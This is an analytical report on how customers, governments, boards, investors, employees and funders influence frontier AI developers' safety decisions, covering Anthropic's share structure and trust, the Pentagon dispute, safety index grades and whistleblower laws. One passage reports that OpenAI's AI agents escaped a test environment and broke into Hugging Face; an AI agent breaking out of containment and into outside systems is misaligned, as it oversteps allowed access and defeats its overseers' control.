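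The longer-term figures favour Claude, but it is hard to tell why. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used credit card data and reported that the number of US consumers paying for Claude rose 75% between January and June. The data company YipitData followed 2,439 people who paid for both services in December 2025. Six months later, about 25% paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. Among people who had paid only for ChatGPT, 80% were still paying.

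Anthropic had other advantages in these months. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) attributes the growth partly to Super Bowl advertisements and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Three weeks before the dispute, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT was already losing market share. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% a year later.

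The sudden jump on the weekend of the dispute is therefore better evidence than the later growth that customers were reacting to it. Some customers acted on a principle that mainly protects other people, though Americans may also have feared surveillance of themselves, and some may have been reacting to the government more than to OpenAI. But they had a simple, highly publicised choice between two companies, and a decision to shorten a round of safety tests would rarely attract such attention.

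### The Pentagon as a customer

A government can do more to a supplier than stop buying from it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic insisted on its two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security systems. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

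The contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost the company more, because contractors with civilian customers must now keep Claude out of their military work and may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful because it punished Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

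ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals court judges found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The third judge disagreed, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

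In late September, Anthropic was considering a further appeal, and Press Rundown reported that the panel had delayed the effect of its decision. The San Francisco ruling remained in force. The appeals court's decision covers work for the Pentagon and does not stop other federal agencies from buying Claude.

Anthropic's limits protect people whom the weapons or the surveillance might harm, but the Pentagon thought they made the product less dependable. Officials with other priorities could use the same purchasing power to reward caution, for example by buying only from developers that let outsiders test their models. Procurement is a powerful way to influence developers, but it pushes them towards whatever the government of the day wants.

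Military demand was already changing developers' policies before this dispute. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic's remaining military work, despite the company's two limits.

### Do safety ratings help?

Customers who want to reward careful developers need to be able to identify them. The institute's AI Safety Index is meant to help. For the July 2026 edition, institute staff collected public documents, test results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They judged companies against fixed standards and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their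 grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
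| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Existential safety, or preparation for losing control of very capable AI, is the weakest area and the one ordinary customers have the least commercial reason to care about. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot will mislead its customers still has to test it.

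The grades have shown little sign so far of changing what developers do. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved and four got worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place. A company that wants only to rank first needs to stay ahead of the others, which is easier when they are weakening their commitments too.

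Over a longer period, some grades have risen. The first index, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have a C. Companies have also published fuller safety plans, but the institute notes that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the European Union at the time. The law may therefore explain more of this improvement than the grades do.

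The institute also tells each company how it could raise its grade with modest effort. It advised Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group. Companies would have more reason to follow this advice if large customers refused to buy from developers below a certain grade. Those customers would need a rating that a rejected developer could not easily dispute, which is hard to produce when grades are confidential and each reviewer chooses how to weight them. An auditor's certificate or the price of a developer's insurance might give customers a stronger basis for refusing.

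## Can boards and investors hold a company to a safety purpose?

A developer's directors appoint its chief executive and oversee its plans, so they can prevent a bad decision, while customers can only reward or punish the company after a decision is made. But in most companies shareholders choose the directors and can replace those who give up profit to protect people outside the company.

### What the law asks of directors

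Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom overrule a business decision that directors made honestly and with proper information, so a board can delay a model's release out of concern that an accident might drive away customers or bring lawsuits. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, argues that the ordinary corporate structure already allows much of what alternative structures promise, including letting managers put the public interest first. He adds that an unusual structure may deter the investors and staff that responsible developers need.

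An ordinary company's board has a weaker legal justification for caution that doesn't benefit shareholders even in the long run. In a public benefit corporation, directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may consider harm to outsiders even if the company would never have to pay for it.

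The law does not specify how much weight directors must give to harm to outsiders. Suppose delaying a model would cost the company $500 million and spare outsiders $1 billion of expected harm. The directors may delay it, but they may also release it because they believe the company's success will benefit humanity later. A court would have little basis for judging their choice. Either decision could fit Anthropic's stated purpose, which is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

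Outsiders have little power to hold a public benefit corporation to its purpose. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, a Delaware company with this status has to report on its public purpose only every other year, and only to its shareholders. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance between profit and purpose, but the people the purpose is supposed to protect can't sue unless they own shares. Michael Dorff, a specialist in business law, compares the status to a friend waiting at the gym, who makes you more likely to turn up but can't force you to.

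A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. The shoe company Allbirds did so in 2026, when it moved into AI computing infrastructure after a long fall in its share price. Fewer than two dozen such corporations are publicly traded, so there is little evidence of how well the form survives pressure from the stock market.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a separate private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

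The prospectus separates ownership from control by dividing the shares into five classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' own holdings | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
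| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Classes E, F and T give their holders no claim on the company's profits.

Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and its seven members, the founders, decide by majority how to vote it. Any four founders can therefore settle a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also keeps about 3.2% of the Class A shares, worth another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%. They could sell many of their own shares and still keep the 50.1%, because the Class F share's votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own.

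Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders' votes effectively decide the other three. But the trustees need additional approval for one of their four seats, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Without it, they would fill only three seats and lack a majority.

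The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. If they thought he was taking too much risk, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace directors and rely on the new ones to do so. Their independence from him is also open to question, because the founders helped choose the first trustees.

Anthropic has changed who can dissolve the trust. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, and the required majority was to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic did not publish the full terms, and the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the consent of all seven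 founders and a majority of voting shareholders, NPR reports.

Investors can therefore no longer remove the trust alone, and a single founder can prevent its removal. The trust is less secure if the founders unite against it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests. The trustees know this and may avoid a dispute they expect to lose.

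The balance will change as the founders leave. Once most have gone and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders will then need several years to replace the whole board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then, but thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

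### Who can stop a release

Anthropic tells investors that it decides case by case whether to release a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. A specialist team first checks whether the model could help cyberattackers, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process.

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Sharma explains that under this policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether planned development or release can go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much of the risk.

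This extra check covers the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. But the chief executive can avoid the check by concluding that the model is safe enough on its own merits. In 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which leaves more to his judgement. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, says he has not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

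The trust and the founders have already agreed on one costly delay. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that this agreement helped the company hold Mythos back for several months, but that its leaders felt they were ahead of their rivals at the time. No case has yet shown whether the trustees could hold back a model the founders wanted to release, or whether either group would wait while a competitor was ahead.

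### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had no legal duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman was back within five days. Venture capital firms, employees with valuable equity and OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, had all pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

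It is still disputed whether the board acted for safety reasons. An independent review concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. But Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought the company's safety mission required it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a board blocks a dangerous model.

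The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive is good evidence of the limits of legal authority. The directors could vote to remove him, but they could not make engineers stay or investors keep paying. A board that wants its decision to last needs the support of enough staff to keep the company running, and enough money to survive if investors object. OpenAI's directors gave the staff only a brief and vague reason. A board that could point to a failed safety test might keep more of its staff, though it would still be asking many of them to accept a fall in the value of their shares.

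In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over individual models. Because OpenAI made this commitment to a public official, someone outside the company can also object if OpenAI breaks it.

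The foundation may still be reluctant to use its powers. Its stake gives it a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such interest in Anthropic's. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which gives him more distance from the business. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Fried thinks the reorganisation left the underlying problem unsolved, according to Fortune (2026).

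### What a 90-day delay would cost

In The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test of Anthropic's public purpose will come when it becomes costly. Sharma suggests that a board should have the finance chief calculate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay before approving any launch.

A rough version is possible for Anthropic. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose it planned for the same growth and margin in the next quarter. It would expect $24.4 billion in revenue and $21.7 billion in costs. Suppose also that it had committed to all those costs in advance, mainly for computing power, and that holding back a new model for 90 days reduced the growth in sales:

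| Growth in sales during the delay | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, as planned | $24.4 billion | $2.7 billion profit | None |
| 22.5% | $20.6 billion | $1.1 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| None | $16.8 billion | $4.9 billion loss | $7.6 billion |

These figures are calculated from assumptions and are not a forecast. The last row comes to about $590 million a week, compared with $63 million in the earlier example, because sales have grown and because the row attributes all of the next quarter's growth to the new model. It also exaggerates the loss, because a company with fewer sales needs less computing power to serve its customers and because some customers will wait. But customers who move to a rival may stay there, so the loss could continue after the 90 days.

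Anthropic could pay for such a delay. It had about $131 billion on hand before it raised another $107 billion in November. But it has also promised to buy computing power worth roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $20 billion a quarter, more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. One contract, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or about $3.75 billion every 90 days, according to the website The State of AI. Anthropic can meet such commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly, so every new contract makes a later delay harder to afford.

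Anthropic's market value could fall by much more than the lost revenue. Mowshowitz reports that third-quarter growth of 45% disappointed investors and that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4%. A 4% fall from the closing value on the first day of trading would be $70 billion, about nine times the revenue lost in the table's last row. A lower share price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees, who hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, though it takes no cash from the company.

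Sharma recommends that a board set aside money for a pause, decide in advance who may order or override one, and set penalties for managers who go around the rules. Anthropic could also make a pause easier by signing shorter or more flexible contracts for computing power, though it would probably pay more or risk running short.

### What shareholders can do

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and the company warns them that they cannot change the result of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote". They can still propose a resolution, and although the founders can defeat it, a large vote in favour would show that investors were worried. Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's finances as its comptroller, told HeadTopics that the structure leaves no route to public accountability through shareholder activism. Anthropic's public shareholders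 have not yet voted on a safety resolution because the company listed too recently, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing.

Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes, resisted such pressure for years, pushing back against shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk but lacked the votes to make the company address it.

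Selling shares is easier but usually has little effect, because another investor buys them and the company loses no money. Index funds buy a company's shares regardless of its safety practices. In many companies, managers worry about a low share price because it invites a takeover, but UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic's structure also makes a hostile merger or tender offer harder. Investors have more influence when a developer needs new money, because they can refuse to buy new shares or agree to buy them only if the developer accepts safety conditions. Anthropic has just raised so much that it may not need more soon, although its computing commitments suggest that it eventually will.

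Shareholders can also sue, claiming that the directors failed to balance profit and purpose or that the company misled investors about its safety practices. But to enforce the trust agreement, Sharma reports, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them until the case ends. That 10% is calculated without the trustees' shares and the Class F share. Each founder's stake of about 3.2% of the Class A shares was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so 10% of that class would be worth more than $60 billion, an amount only a very large institution or a broad coalition could hold.

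Anthropic, the trustees and Founder LLC can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but the agreement also governs their conduct. If they all agreed to ignore one of its terms, few outsiders could challenge them.

### Should founders have the last word?

Supporters of founder control fear that ordinary shareholders would push a developer to move faster. Most people who buy Anthropic's shares want a good return, and they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Founders who cannot lose their positions in a shareholder vote can accept a bad quarter. Anthropic has also told investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, so they will find it harder to complain if that happens.

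Anthropic's founders may care less about the share price than their wealth suggests. They have said they will give 80% of their equity to charity, though the pledge is voluntary and would leave each of them more than $4 billion. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's models are safe, and shareholders cannot force him by vote to move faster.

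When a founder controls the votes, investors cannot make him keep his promise, and those who might want more caution cannot require it. A pension fund that owns shares across the economy would lose money if an AI accident damaged hundreds of other companies, so it has a financial reason to consider some of the harm that a developer ignores. Under Anthropic's structure, such a fund can explain its concerns to the founders but cannot overrule them.

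A company protected from its shareholders still has to compete with its rivals. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Founders who believe this have a reason to race even if their own positions are secure.

Fried and Reiter are sceptical for a different reason. They study "mission guardians", people whom a company empowers to override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians may go too far, because they answer to nobody but themselves, and may harm both investors and the mission. Critics usually expect guardians to give in to commercial pressure.

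Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board the power to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked without public conflict for about two decades. In 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The dispute led to boycotts and lawsuits, and cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI, where all but one of the original directors left and the researchers most concerned about safety eventually did too, some to found potential competitors.

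Two cases are not much evidence, and the cause of the OpenAI crisis is uncertain. The ice cream case also lacks the risk of catastrophe, which matters most in AI. If a release could cause a catastrophe, preventing it might be worth losing billions of dollars in market value, even to many shareholders. But both cases suggest that guardians can lose a dispute if they start it without first checking whether the company's owners, staff or partners can reverse the result.

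Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because rivals without guardians would take the opportunities those companies gave up. This fits Gan's race model, in which a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such committees, so the requirement would matter most for other developers. Its effect would depend on whether committee members could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

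## Can employees and research funders change what is built?

A chief executive who can overrule the board still needs researchers and engineers to build the model. These employees can refuse to work on it, warn the public or leave. Research funders can also influence what is built, because they help decide which safety methods are available to developers.

### What gives employees power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a developer that loses several of them at once could lose months of progress. Pressure from employees helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. A single resignation does a company much less harm, so an employee who would leave if a hundred colleagues did too may stay, for much the same reason that a company keeps racing when its rivals do.

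Employees also know things that customers and regulators do not, such as which tests a model failed and whether managers cut a review short.

Equity often discourages employees from using their power to change what is built. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become theirs to keep) only after a period of work. Someone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, and someone who stays loses money if caution lowers the share price. For an employee with $10 million of Anthropic shares, a 4% fall would cost $400,000. But an employee who already owns valuable shares can also afford to resign, so equity probably discourages people from speaking up most shortly before it vests or before they can sell it.

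Confidentiality terms can discourage employees from speaking out. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that the alleged use of such agreements at AI companies still deters current and former staff from reporting problems.

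Employees are also easier to replace when many applicants want their jobs, and AI now does part of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in 2026. If that share keeps rising, a walkout will delay the next model less, and fewer people will see how the company made it.

### A letter from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

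The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Their views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

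John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for helping to create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies would rather pace if they knew their rivals would too. But a signature shows only that someone is willing in principle, and rivals still can't use it to check what the company is training.

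OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

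Many of the signatories were executives, so the letter was hardly a revolt against management, and they asked no company to act alone. In an earlier, more demanding letter, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon.

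### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he called for companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving AI capabilities might be necessary.

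Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

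*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger did not have to resign to say so, which suggests that at least some senior staff can criticise Anthropic from within. They may have more influence than someone who leaves, because a resignation attracts attention once but removes a worried person from the meetings where colleagues decide what to train.

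### Did the letter or the resignation change anything?

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer, but Altman said that the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On the day the letter appeared, he said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development. The breach came before the letter and could explain both OpenAI's endorsement and many of the signatures.

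The case that Coxon had some influence is stronger. Amodei soon published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times describes the essay as a response to the resignation. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Anthropic had endorsed it, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay more than Amodei's views. Public statements cannot establish whether the letter or the resignation had an effect, since executives might have made them after the breach anyway. A record of a company changing a training plan because of either one would be stronger evidence.

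Development had not obviously slowed. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. This doesn't rule out some effect, since the pace might otherwise have been even faster. The signatories also did not get what they had asked for from the White House accord of September 2026, which does not cover speed.

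### Protection for employees who report a danger

Employees who report problems need protection from dismissal. California's SB 53 (2025) forbids frontier developers to punish staff for certain disclosures or use contracts to prevent those disclosures. Any employee can report a breach of the law. "Covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

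If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could give a board information that managers would otherwise keep from it.

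The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* share much of their wording but give employees different remedies.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, enacted 2025 | All employees | Breaches of the law; for covered employees, also catastrophic danger | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees; fine of up to $10,000 |
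| Connecticut, from October 2026 | All employees | Matters under the general whistleblower law; for covered employees, also catastrophic danger | Attorney general can seek a court order and up to $1,000 per violation |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Covered employees; others under the general Whistleblower Act | Breaches of the AI law; for covered employees, also catastrophic danger | No specific fine for retaliation and no right to sue under the AI law; the Whistleblower Act still applies |
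| European Union, from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | Ban on retaliation, which member states must implement |

Along with its new AI law, Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act to protect people who report breaches of that law in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. In Europe, people can report breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Some member states may be late in extending whistleblower protection to people who make these reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

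New York's law on frontier AI has no comparable whistleblower section, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). But the state's general whistleblower law is in some ways broader than California's. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's general law covers contractors and protects warnings about serious danger to even one person.

California's protection for warnings about catastrophe is much narrower. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A safety researcher who expects a criminal to use the model for an enormous cyberattack could not rely on this provision, because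 a human would be directing the attack.

Contractors, who often test models for developers, have no whistleblower protection under California's SB 53. Amendments removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain staff and certain kinds of threat.

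LawAI doubts that a $10,000 fine would deter a large developer. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about five seconds. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat. LawAI also notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a warning if the company has broken no law, so the state may protect an employee from dismissal without acting on the danger the employee reported.

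SB 53 does not explicitly protect public warnings such as Coxon's. It would also do little for someone who, like Coxon, worries that competition will lead companies to cut corners later but has no violation to report.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would let employees report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Someone who suffered retaliation could win back the job and receive double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The bill's remedy could be weaker for employees who hold unvested shares. If lost pay means only salary, an employee who earns $400,000 a year, spends a year out of work and forfeits $5 million of unvested shares would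 receive $800,000.

### How money changes a researcher's choices

Research funders mostly influence people outside the leading developers, though developers can adopt what those people discover.

A grant mainly changes which topic a researcher works on. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Scientists did change direction, but even a small change took a substantial amount of money. AI safety funders may therefore get more for their money by funding people whose work is already close to the subject.

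Fellowships can reach people before they have chosen a field. In 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students $150,000 for a year's work on the safety of very capable AI, half of it as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Computing time also matters to established academics, who may have no other way to test a good idea on a large model. But a developer that supplies computing time or access to its model gains a say in who can study its products.

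Prizes pay for results instead of plans, so funders do not have to guess who will succeed. Researchers who do not win are not paid, which puts off people who cannot afford to work unpaid. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. All received third prizes, and the organisers found none good enough for a higher award.

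As a condition of publication, funders, journals and conferences can also require researchers to share their data, withhold details that would help an attacker, or discuss the harm their work might do. These requirements change what researchers disclose, and may also change which projects researchers begin if they learn of them early enough.

### Did impact statements change research?

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. The organisers reported rejecting four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

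*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements. Researchers discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm, but they differed in how specific and how certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and compared researchers' willingness to discuss harms as well as benefits. It concluded that a requirement to write these statements needs clear guidance and the right incentives.

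NeurIPS had already replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist included a question about negative effects on society.

The requirement clearly changed what authors wrote, but neither study measured whether it changed what they chose to research. Authors wrote the statements when the work was largely finished, so the requirement came too late to redirect those projects. A funder that asks about harm before it awards a grant has a better chance of redirecting a project, because it can still refuse to pay for it.

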